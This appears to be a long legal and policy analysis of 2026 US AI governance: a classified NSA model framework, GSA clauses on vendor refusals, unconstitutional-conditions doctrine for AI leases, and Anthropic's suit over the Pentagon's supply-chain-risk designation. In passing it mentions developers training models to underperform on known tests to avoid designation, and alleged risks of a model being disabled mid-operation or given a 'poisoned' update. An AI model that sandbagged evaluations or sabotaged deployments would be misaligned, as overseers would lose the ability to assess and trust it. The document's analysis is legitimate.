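A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Constantin reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (*The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked which models it covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The NSA seems to want access to more than the most dangerous models. DiMolfetta reported in August that the agency's deputy director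 had not named the participating companies (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

### Whether this amounts to a license

Conner had already argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. The best evidence comes from the weeks after the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

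The export controls were compulsory, but the government imposed them through its licensing power. Their formal scope may have been narrower than their effect. The Brennan Center (2026) described them as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which is compatible with Conner's account if Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough to keep the service open. OpenAI's delay is a less clear case because it followed a request. The company may have agreed because it feared similar controls, wanted to keep a large customer happy, or thought a limited release was sensible.

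Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the order invokes no statute that would support a permit scheme, and that courts would quickly block one. The administration's later dealings with developers were also voluntary in form. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed White House commitments on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats these commitments as a continuation of self-regulation.

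Under a true license, everyone in a class must apply, officials can refuse, and acting without permission is illegal. The order gives the framework none of these features. "De facto license" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, since the company waited for approval that it apparently thought it could not do without. The term is too strong for the whole system, because there is no public evidence that every developer must wait for approval or that every agency will buy only from developers that do.

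Procurement could still bring the framework closer to a license without any new order. Section 2 already directs the government to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get access to covered models where appropriate. If agencies bought these models only from participating developers, a developer that didn't participate could still release a model to private customers, but it would lose federal sales and perhaps sales to government contractors. The effect on its behavior would depend on how large those sales are, and Tillipman notes that federal contracts are a small part of the leading companies' revenue.

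### A threshold that outsiders cannot see

The NSA's threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is too low, too high or applied differently to two competitors. A bidder that lost a contract because of a designation might be able to challenge the agency's scoring, but not necessarily the classified benchmark behind it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director controls both the standard and how it is applied, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. There are also no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access.

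The reply is that if the test were published, developers could train their models to do well on known questions, or to do badly if they wanted to avoid designation. Attackers would also learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Tillipman accepts this argument for the test questions, scoring methods and threat scenarios, but not for the standard itself. She proposes that CAISI publish a common method, that independent assessors apply it, and that the NSA supply classified details in a confidential annex.

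That seems right for a threshold that affects who can sell to the government. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still tell candidates that they must be able to park. The government could similarly publish a description such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help", while keeping the actual software and targets secret. Developers would then know roughly which models to submit, and judges would have a standard to compare the decision against.

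An outside assessor would help only if it were independent enough. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a technical error, but they might be reluctant to report that their sponsor had used the threshold to punish a company.

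A published threshold would still be an incomplete measure of risk. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger, public or classified, should serve only as an initial screen. A developer can improve a model after its first assessment, for example with more training, so a contract that relies on the designation should require a new assessment after any major change.

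### Using purchases to remove safeguards

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy, the subject of its dispute with Anthropic, applied only to defense contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA) then tried to write a similar rule for civilian agencies.

GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it overrode the vendor's usual terms where the two conflicted. It did not require vendors to retrain models or change their weights.

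The exception for weights protected fewer safeguards than it might seem to. Developers train some refusals into a model and add others through instructions and filters around it. The draft seems to have been aimed at the second kind, but Tillipman points out that the two are hard to separate. Some filters exist because the model gives unreliable answers to medical or legal questions, so a vendor that removed one might break the same clause's requirement that answers be truthful. The draft applied to every kind of AI system, so it could have affected safety limits on autonomous machines as well as chatbots.

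The refusal ban was in one of the paragraphs the draft left open to negotiation, so an agency and a vendor could have agreed to revise it for an individual order. Tillipman expected most agencies to accept the standard terms instead. A vendor that wanted to keep its safeguards would have had to negotiate for them in each order.

After strong objections from industry, GSA published a narrower draft in June. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, says it corrects much of the first version's overreach and criticizes it mainly for vague rules on data. Neither that analysis nor the requirements summary by the procurement news service PubKGroup mentions an "any lawful" license or a ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports other concessions, including a chance for vendors to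 fix a breach before GSA can end a contract for cause.

GSA issued the clause around October 1 as a deviation that took effect on October 19. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) doesn't mention either disputed term. GSA appears to have dropped them, but officers can also change existing contracts, so a vendor should check the clause in its own contract.

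| | March draft | June draft | Version issued in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All AI systems that contractors supply or use in the work | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | AI the government buys, but generally not contractors' internal tools |
| "Any lawful" use | Required | No such term reported | No such term reported |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned | No ban reported | No ban reported |
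| When the government can suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Duties on suppliers | Contractor responsible for every AI provider | Passed to subcontractors in specified roles | Passed only to subcontractors that handle government data |

The March draft also carried out Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". These principles call for truthful answers and ideological neutrality. Truthfulness clearly bears on the quality of what an agency buys. Neutrality is harder to write into a contract, because a vendor can't know in advance which answers an official will consider ideological.

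Agencies have nevertheless put the order into contracts. An Energy Department letter makes compliance "material" to receiving a contract and being paid, and its clause applies to subcontractors at every level. GSA's October clause mostly replaces the principles with "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. But Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and that vendors must supply documents about the principles on request. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the new wording still leaves some room for an official to pressure a vendor.

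National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued within days of Executive Order 14409, directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. A vendor may therefore lose all its defense and intelligence work, which makes it riskier to insist on a safeguard in any one agreement.

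GSA's October clause helps an agency that wants to keep safeguards in place. The vendor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, and the agency can test the model and suspend its use. But the clause doesn't require the vendor to keep the guardrails, so an agency that wants that duty has to add it itself.

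## Checking a condition against constitutional rights

A condition can violate the Constitution even when a statute clearly authorizes it. The example lease's ban on campaigning against AI safety laws would do so, even though the agency could have refused to lease the land at all. It is hard to see at first how the offer wrongs the developer, since it gives the developer an option it would not otherwise have.

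As a Massachusetts judge in 1892, Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the firing of a policeman for political activity, reasoning that the man had a right to talk politics but "no constitutional right to be a policeman". On this view, the power to refuse a benefit includes the lesser power to grant it on terms that restrict a constitutional right.

The Supreme Court later rejected that reasoning. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas state college did not renew the contract of a teacher who had criticized its governing board. The Court held that he could sue even if he had no right to the job, because otherwise officials could deny benefits to suppress speech they had no power to ban. Holmes's argument still comes up, though. In October 2026 a Justice Department lawyer defended cuts to Harvard's research grants by telling an appeals court that "there's no First Amendment right to money", according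 to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026).

### Why government can't set any terms it likes

Kathleen Sullivan, then a Harvard law professor, gave one of the best-known explanations in *Unconstitutional Conditions* (1989), which focuses on how these bargains affect society rather than on whether one person consented freely. The bargains give officials power over matters that the Constitution leaves to private people. They also divide people who hold the same right, since those who need the benefit give up the right and everyone else keeps it. If the invented developers Alder and Birch signed the example lease, they would have to stay silent about AI laws, while Dogwood, which has enough land of its own, could still lobby. Sullivan wanted courts to review conditions that pressure rights such as free speech as strictly as they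 would review direct bans.

In *Bargaining with the State* (1993), Richard Epstein of the University of Chicago argued from economics that a government can use its monopoly to extract concessions, because people often can't go elsewhere as they usually can when they dislike a seller's terms. Companies acting separately may also give up a right that they would have refused to give up together. Epstein would therefore accept conditions that prevent harm to others and distrust those that mainly shift wealth or power. That test supports a duty to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, but weighs against the government's 15% share of Nvidia's China revenue.

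Courts have adopted neither theory. Under Epstein's theory, judges would decide whether each bargain makes society better off, and they would protect economic freedoms that courts largely stopped protecting in the 1930s. Sullivan's theory works well for analyzing the campaigning ban but poorly for an inspection clause.

A simpler rule would forbid government to penalize people for using their rights but let it withhold gifts. That rule would be hard to apply because penalties and withheld gifts are hard to tell apart. Suppose one agency charges its tenants $10 million a year, with a $2 million discount for those that stay out of politics. Another charges $8 million, with a $2 million surcharge for those that campaign. Tenants that campaign pay $10 million and the rest pay $8 million under both schedules, but the first looks like a withheld gift and the second like a fine.

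To decide whether a condition penalizes a tenant for using a right, a court needs a baseline, meaning the treatment the tenant could expect if it had not used that right. Seth Kreimer proposed three in *Allocational Sanctions* (1984): what the person had before, what others in the same position get, and what the government would do if it could not use the condition. These can give different answers. Suppose an agency refuses to lease federal land to a developer because it lobbies. If the developer has never leased federal land, it loses nothing by the first baseline. By the second, it is penalized if other tenants may lobby freely. By the third, it is penalized if the agency wants the rent and the power plant enough that it would have signed the lease had it been unable to impose the condition.

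### A sequence of questions

The Supreme Court has never settled on a baseline. It has decided cases on narrower grounds, which a drafter can put in order:

1. Does the term make the company give up a constitutional right? If not, the drafter only has to worry about statutes.
2. Could the government impose the same duty directly? If so, it can also attach the duty to a benefit.
3. If it could not, does the term define what the government is providing, or does it control what the company does elsewhere?
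4. Does the term take property or permit a search? Each of these has a test of its own.
5. Are officials using the term against this company because of something it said?

For most duties in a commercial lease, the check ends at the first step. A duty to install better locks costs money, but courts uphold ordinary business regulation if it has any rational purpose.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) settles the second step. Congress had told universities that they would lose federal funds if any part of the university gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. Law schools objected because the military excluded openly gay people. The Court unanimously upheld the condition, reasoning that because Congress could have ordered the schools to admit the recruiters, it could also make access a condition of funding. The schools remained free to criticize the military. However, the Court was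 discussing the powers of Congress, and an agency still needs statutory authority for each term it imposes.

The two leading cases on the third step reached opposite results. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court allowed the government to forbid abortion counseling in family planning projects it funded. The clinics could still offer it in a separate program with other money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), Congress had required groups that received funding for HIV work to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck this down because a group cannot hold a belief in its funded work and stay neutral the rest of the time, so the condition controlled what the groups said with their own money.

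Chief Justice Roberts wrote in the 2013 case that the line is "hardly clear", because the government can always redefine its program to include the condition. An agency could announce a program of leasing land to "politically neutral developers" and say that the campaigning ban merely defines the program. The Court had already rejected this kind of redefinition, which it said would reduce the First Amendment to "a simple semantic exercise". A better test is whether the company can still exercise the right elsewhere, on its own time and with its own money.

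In a second case between the same parties, in 2020, the Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A chip license could therefore impose speech restrictions on a data center operator in Abu Dhabi that a lease in Kentucky could not impose on an American developer.

### Land, searches and secrets

Four cases limit what a government can demand from someone who needs a permit to build. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a beach house, and the commission demanded a public path across their beach because the new house would block the view from the road. The path would not improve that view, so the Court found no nexus between the demand and the harm. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the harm. The city wanted part of a store's land for a bicycle path, but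 its finding that the path "could" offset some of the extra traffic from a larger store was not enough.

*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money and to permits that an agency refuses because the owner won't pay. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a man had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put up a prefabricated house. The Court held that a fee isn't exempt from the tests just because a legislature set it.

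These cases probably don't apply when the government leases its own land. They protect owners who already have a right to use their property and need permission to exercise it, whereas a developer has no right to build on an Army base. They would apply if a county required a developer to pay $5 million into an AI safety research fund to get a permit for a data center on the developer's own land. The fund would do nothing about traffic, noise or water use, so the demand would fail the *Nollan* test. The federal government could require the same payment in a lease with much less constitutional risk, provided the leasing statute allowed it.

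Inspection conditions raise Fourth Amendment questions, because the amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to get a neutral review of the demand before complying. The Court said it had recognized only four industries that the government can inspect more freely: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. A court might someday add frontier AI, but that is too uncertain for a drafter to rely on.

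Consent is the easier route. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts, and the Court held that he had given up his privacy in business records related to those contracts. The Court later set aside the judgment on other grounds, but the reasoning remains useful. Its limit to contract-related records is also important, since the contractor had not agreed to inspection of the rest of his business.

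Trade secrets are property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), pesticide makers had to give the government their test data to sell their products. The Court held that a company had no claim to compensation if it handed over data knowing the government might use or disclose it. The company did have a claim if the government had promised secrecy when it received the data and later broke that promise. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limited *Monsanto* by refusing to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers had to give up part of their crop. A developer could use *Horne* against a law that made it surrender secrets to release a model. The developer would have more trouble using *Horne* against the same requirement in a lease of federal land, because federal land plainly is a special benefit.

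### What courts did with funding conditions in 2025 and 2026

The Harvard case was the largest recent test of the doctrine. In April 2025 federal agencies demanded changes to the university's governance, more "viewpoint diversity" and an end to some diversity programs. Harvard refused, and the agencies began freezing its grants within hours (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *President and Fellows of Harvard College v. Department of Health*, 2025). Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard that September and restored more than $2.6 billion in research funding. The government said it was fighting antisemitism, but she found that the research had little to do with discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*, 2026).

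Judge Burroughs found both unlawful retaliation and unconstitutional conditions, and Harvard University's appeal brief, *Harvard v. HHS* (2026), defends the two findings separately. A retaliation claim depends on why officials acted, so a company can win even if the term they enforced was lawful, whereas an unconstitutional condition is unlawful whatever the officials' motives.

The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on October 5, 2026, and had not ruled by early December. The government now mainly argues that the case is in the wrong court, because the grants are contracts and only the Court of Federal Claims can decide disputes over money due under a contract. Harvard's lawyer replied that the university wants an order against future retaliation, which that court cannot give. The Harvard Crimson reported that all three judges seemed skeptical of the government. Judge Sandra Lynch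 pointed out that the government had made no findings and conducted no investigation under Title VI, the civil rights law that governs such cuts.

An AI company leasing a government site would face the same dispute over which court should hear its case. If an agency ended the lease after the company criticized the government, the company would want to keep the site, so a court that mainly awards money would suit it poorly. It should therefore base its claim on the First Amendment rather than on the wording of the lease.

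In a similar case about grants to University of California researchers, lower courts found that the government had likely violated the First Amendment. On November 16, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, and the lawsuit will continue, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026). Declining to hear an appeal does not endorse the lower courts' rulings. On November 12, however, Seventh Circuit judges seemed doubtful that cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants amounted to viewpoint discrimination, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*.

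The government has had more success defending certification requirements. An executive order of January 2025 told agencies to make every contractor and grant recipient certify that it runs no diversity programs that violate federal antidiscrimination law. The Fourth Circuit refused to block this requirement in February 2026, in an opinion attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026). The court reasoned that nobody has a First Amendment right to run a program that breaks the law. The judges admitted that the words "any programs", which cover work that the government does not fund, gave them "some pause, but not enough".

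The challengers' case was harder to win because they had attacked the order as a whole, before any agency had enforced the certification against them. They could still sue later if an agency misread antidiscrimination law and punished them for a lawful program. In October a Maryland judge also declined to block the 2026 order that makes contractors disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities", according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*.

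The same words, "any programs", led to a different result in the Ninth Circuit. Thirty-one cities, counties and local agencies challenged terms that two federal departments had added to grants already awarded. Judge McKeown (2026), in *County of King v. Turner*, held for the majority that the departments could prohibit discrimination in the programs they funded but not in a recipient's other activities, because Title VI covers only programs that receive federal money. She also rejected bans on using homelessness grants to promote "gender ideology" or illegal immigration. The departments had relied on a clause allowing terms that make the program "effective and efficient", which she read as covering terms that help the homelessness program work.

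The two circuits' rulings don't really contradict each other, because the Fourth Circuit decided a constitutional claim against an order on its face, while the Ninth Circuit decided whether statutes authorized terms in actual grants. Judge Patrick Bumatay agreed that the antidiscrimination terms went too far but would have upheld the others, so judges in another circuit could well side with the government.

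Trial courts have also blocked similar terms. In July a judge blocked anti-DEI grant conditions for 11 cities and counties in California and Oregon, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Judge blocks Trump anti-DEI conditions on California, Oregon grants* (2026). In August another court threw out conditions that the health and housing departments had imposed, and its ruling covered every recipient, according to the law firm memo *Federal Court Vacates HHS and HUD Grant Conditions Tied to DEI*.

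The grant terms made recipients agree in advance that compliance was "material" under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages for fraud. McKeown held that the departments had no authority to demand this, because Congress defined "material" and courts decide whether a breach fits the definition. The Energy Department's terms on "unbiased AI principles" also use the word "material". Those are purchase terms under different statutes, so the ruling does not settle whether they are valid, but it gives vendors a good argument against them.

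### Verdicts on the example lease

The table applies the questions to the five duties as the example lease states them.

| Duty | Right a tenant could invoke | Could Congress order it directly? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Staff privacy, at most | Yes | Valid |
| Give evaluators access before release | Freedom from searches; trade secrets | Probably, with safeguards | Valid for models tied to the site, doubtful for others |
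| Report serious incidents | Freedom from compelled speech | Yes | Valid |
| Publish a safety framework and keep to it | Freedom from compelled speech | Probably, if it is factual | Probably valid, but needs careful wording |
| Refrain from campaigning against AI safety laws | Free speech | No | Invalid |

Protecting model weights is conduct, and a developer has no constitutional right to leave them exposed. Staff vetting comes closest to raising a constitutional problem. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld background checks on contractors' employees at a federal laboratory, so ordinary vetting should be safe, though a rule that excluded people because of their ethnic origin would not be.

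The evaluation duty is harder to defend than it looks because it covers "each new model", including models that the tenant trains on private land. By signing, the tenant consents to tests that might otherwise count as a search. *Zap* supports consent to inspect what relates to the contract, but a model with no connection to the site is more like the rest of the contractor's business. An agency should therefore limit the duty to models that the tenant trains, stores or runs at the site. It should also limit evaluators' access to what is reasonable for a safety evaluation, which includes the model and its test results but not the developer's email.

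*Monsanto* gives both sides a reason to specify in the lease who may see trade secrets. If the lease lists who in government may see the evaluation results, the tenant has accepted that disclosure. If it promises complete secrecy and an official later passes a training method to a rival, the government may owe compensation. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority also commit a crime.

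Requiring a company to report incidents literally compels speech, but so does requiring it to file a tax return. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court said that agencies may require reports to check that a company is obeying the law. A corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, so it cannot refuse to report because the incident might expose it to prosecution. The lease should require the company to report facts, such as what the model did and when staff noticed, but not who was morally to blame.

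Making a company publish a framework raises a more serious problem, because the government is compelling it to speak to the public. The government's best argument comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Court allowed this because the disclosure was "purely factual and uncontroversial", concerned the lawyer's own services, and was reasonably related to preventing deception. A disclosure requirement still fails if it is unjustified or too burdensome.

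The Supreme Court read that rule narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centers that oppose abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), holding that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech and extremism. Those reports concerned the companies' own services, but they required opinions on contested subjects.

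A safety framework contains both facts and opinions. The tests a developer runs, the results that would stop a release and the name of the executive who decides are facts about its own product. Whether a model could escape human control is a question on which experts disagree. If the lease made a developer declare that its models pose a catastrophic risk, the declaration would closely resemble the anti-prostitution pledge that the Court struck down in 2013. The agency should therefore require the developer to describe what it does, and allow the developer to add that it thinks the precautions are unnecessary. The second half of the duty, following the framework, is a promise about conduct and raises little difficulty.

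The campaigning ban fails at every step. Political speech by corporations has full protection under *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), so Congress could not impose the ban directly. The ban covers what a tenant says anywhere, even with its own money. It also favors one side, because a tenant could still campaign for AI safety laws. Forbidding all lobbying on AI would make the ban neutral but would not fix the other defects.

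The government can lawfully impose some similar limits. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress need not subsidize lobbying, so an agency that lowers rent in return for safety spending can refuse to count lobbying costs. In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on campaign contributions by individual federal contractors because officials might otherwise trade contracts for donations. The ban did not limit what those contractors could say about politics.

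Even the valid duties can be enforced unlawfully. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler lost his county contract after criticizing the commissioners, and the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for such criticism. If a government landlord overlooked late incident reports from every tenant except one whose chief executive had criticized the President's AI policy, that tenant could also claim retaliation.

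*Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* (Grossi, 2026) argues that courts should make such claims easier to win. If a company showed a suspicious pattern and its dependence on a government benefit, officials would have to prove they would have acted anyway. Existing law already shifts the burden to the government after a plaintiff proves that speech was a substantial reason for the decision, so the proposal mainly lowers what the company must show first. The government could still reject a company's terms and buy elsewhere under the proposal.

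### Extending the security duty to the whole company

Suppose the agency rewrites the first duty so that the tenant must protect all its model weights to the named standard at every site it owns or rents. This would protect the public much better than guarding one site.

A safety condition is not unconstitutional merely because it reaches beyond the benefit. The 2013 ruling on the anti-prostitution pledge prevents government from using a benefit to control speech outside the program, but securing a server is not speech. And under *FAIR*, a university could lose money for its science departments because of how its law school treated military recruiters.

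The duty becomes much weaker under the leasing statute, because courts could read its general phrases as narrowly as McKeown read the grant clause. An agency leasing land for national defense could argue that stolen weights are a danger wherever the theft happens. A tenant would reply that Congress authorized the agency to manage a site, not a whole company's security. In the Fourth Circuit, the government could defend the words "any programs" by saying it was only asking recipients to obey existing law. It could not say that here, because no American statute yet requires developers to meet a named standard for model weights.

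Inspections also become harder to justify. Few people would think it unreasonable for a landlord to inspect a building on its own land. But consent to enter every private office and data center a company uses is much broader than the consent the contractor gave in *Zap*, and a court might refuse to enforce it without a warrant or a neutral review. The agency could instead ask for an annual certificate from an independent assessor, which would avoid sending officials into private buildings.

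Fewer developers would sign, too. Birch, for example, would build elsewhere if protecting all its sites cost more than the $120 million it stood to gain from the federal land. The agency would then get no protection at all.

A narrower extension would avoid most of these problems. The duty could cover any model that the tenant trains or runs on the federal site, including copies it keeps elsewhere. The agency can explain how covering those copies serves the lease, because securing the original achieves little if a thief can take an identical copy from another building. The agency would still need a statute to protect models that are never trained or run on the site.

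### Whether a model is speech

These conclusions assume that training and releasing a model are mostly conduct rather than speech, which courts have not settled. Some courts have held that computer code can be speech, including the Sixth Circuit in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Model weights seem closer to the DVD program. People can read source code to learn how it works, but almost nobody reads a model's billions of weights, and a model acting as an agent can break into a computer without communicating with anyone.

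On the other side, FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed with four other groups in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, compares a developer's decisions about what its model will say or refuse to a newspaper's editorial judgment. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. The comparison is good for a refusal to write propaganda but less convincing for a filter that stops a model from running an attack on a power grid, because that filter is more a safety device than an editorial judgment.

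The Supreme Court left the harder cases open in *Moody*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether people still make an expressive choice when they leave decisions to an AI system. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The court that left California's training-data law in force did apply First Amendment scrutiny to xAI's challenge. A company's published statements about AI safety are much easier to classify because they are speech on any view.

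If courts fully accepted FIRE's argument, it would restrict governments that want more safeguards as well as those that want fewer. A developer that could refuse to remove a filter because the filter is its own expression could also refuse to add one. The argument would have little effect on the example lease because none of the lease's duties requires a model to say anything in particular, and a newspaper has to obey fire codes and data-security rules like any other business.

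The effect would be much larger if an agency could also delay releases. Courts call an order that stops speech before publication a prior restraint, and they almost never allow one. If releasing a model is speech, a clause that made a tenant wait for official approval would probably be unconstitutional. The evaluation duty avoids this problem only if the tenant can release the model whether or not the evaluators have finished. The lease should therefore give the evaluators a fixed period, such as 30 days from receiving a working model, and state that the tenant may release the model when the period ends.

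## When a company refuses the terms: the Anthropic cases

A company is supposed to be free to refuse a condition. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon wanted that would have removed limits on how the military could use an AI model, and the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defense contractor. Two federal courts have ruled on those measures, with opposite results. Much of what the courts said also applies to an agency that wants to add safeguards.

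### From a contract dispute to a ban

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and most of the facts are undisputed. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

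In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Secretary Pete Hegseth turned that request into general policy with his "any lawful use" memo of January 9, 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. He also made his case publicly in a long essay and a newspaper interview.

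On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies from working with it, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei published his refusal on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

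The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. The designation rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which defines risk more broadly. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

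Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under FASCSA to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

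### The California ruling

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including retaliation for speech. To win such a claim, a company must show that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The burden then shifts to the government.

Lin readily accepted the first point because Anthropic was arguing publicly about the limits of military AI, and no one disputed the second. To determine motive, she relied on what officials had written. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in a post, and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press.

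The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, noting that the restrictions had been in force for two years and nobody had called them a security risk until the dispute reached the news. The government had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger.

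The central legal question was whether the government had used its power as a regulator or its power as an employer and customer. Courts give the government little room to punish speech when it regulates the public as a sovereign. They give it more room when it employs people or hires contractors, because it has to get work done with them. In those cases, courts apply the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which weighs the speaker's interest in commenting on public matters against the government's interest in running its operations effectively. The Supreme Court extended the test from employees to contractors in *Umbehr*, the case of the Kansas trash hauler.

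Lin held that *Pickering* applies when an agency ends a contract or declines to award one, and that these measures went well beyond that. The government permanently barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to stop dealing with it, even on matters unrelated to the military. Officials also made a public example of the company, which deters other companies. Lin considered all this an exercise of sovereign power. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not extend beyond decisions to keep or end a contractual relationship.

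Lin applied *Pickering* anyway and reached the same result. The proper limits on the government's use of AI are a matter of public concern, so the government needed a legitimate interest that outweighed Anthropic's speech. It cited national security and its loss of trust in the company. She found that the measures went far beyond addressing any such risk, because they covered agencies with no role in national security. The government's conduct also made its fear hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defense, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and by April the White House was discussing joint work on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

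The second ground was due process. The measures damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to be considered for federal work like any other company. Except in an emergency, the government must give notice and a chance to respond before doing that, and Lin found no emergency. The record suggests that an early hearing could have tested the government's security claims. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model after deployment and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then shifted its argument to the risk of a "poisoned" update.

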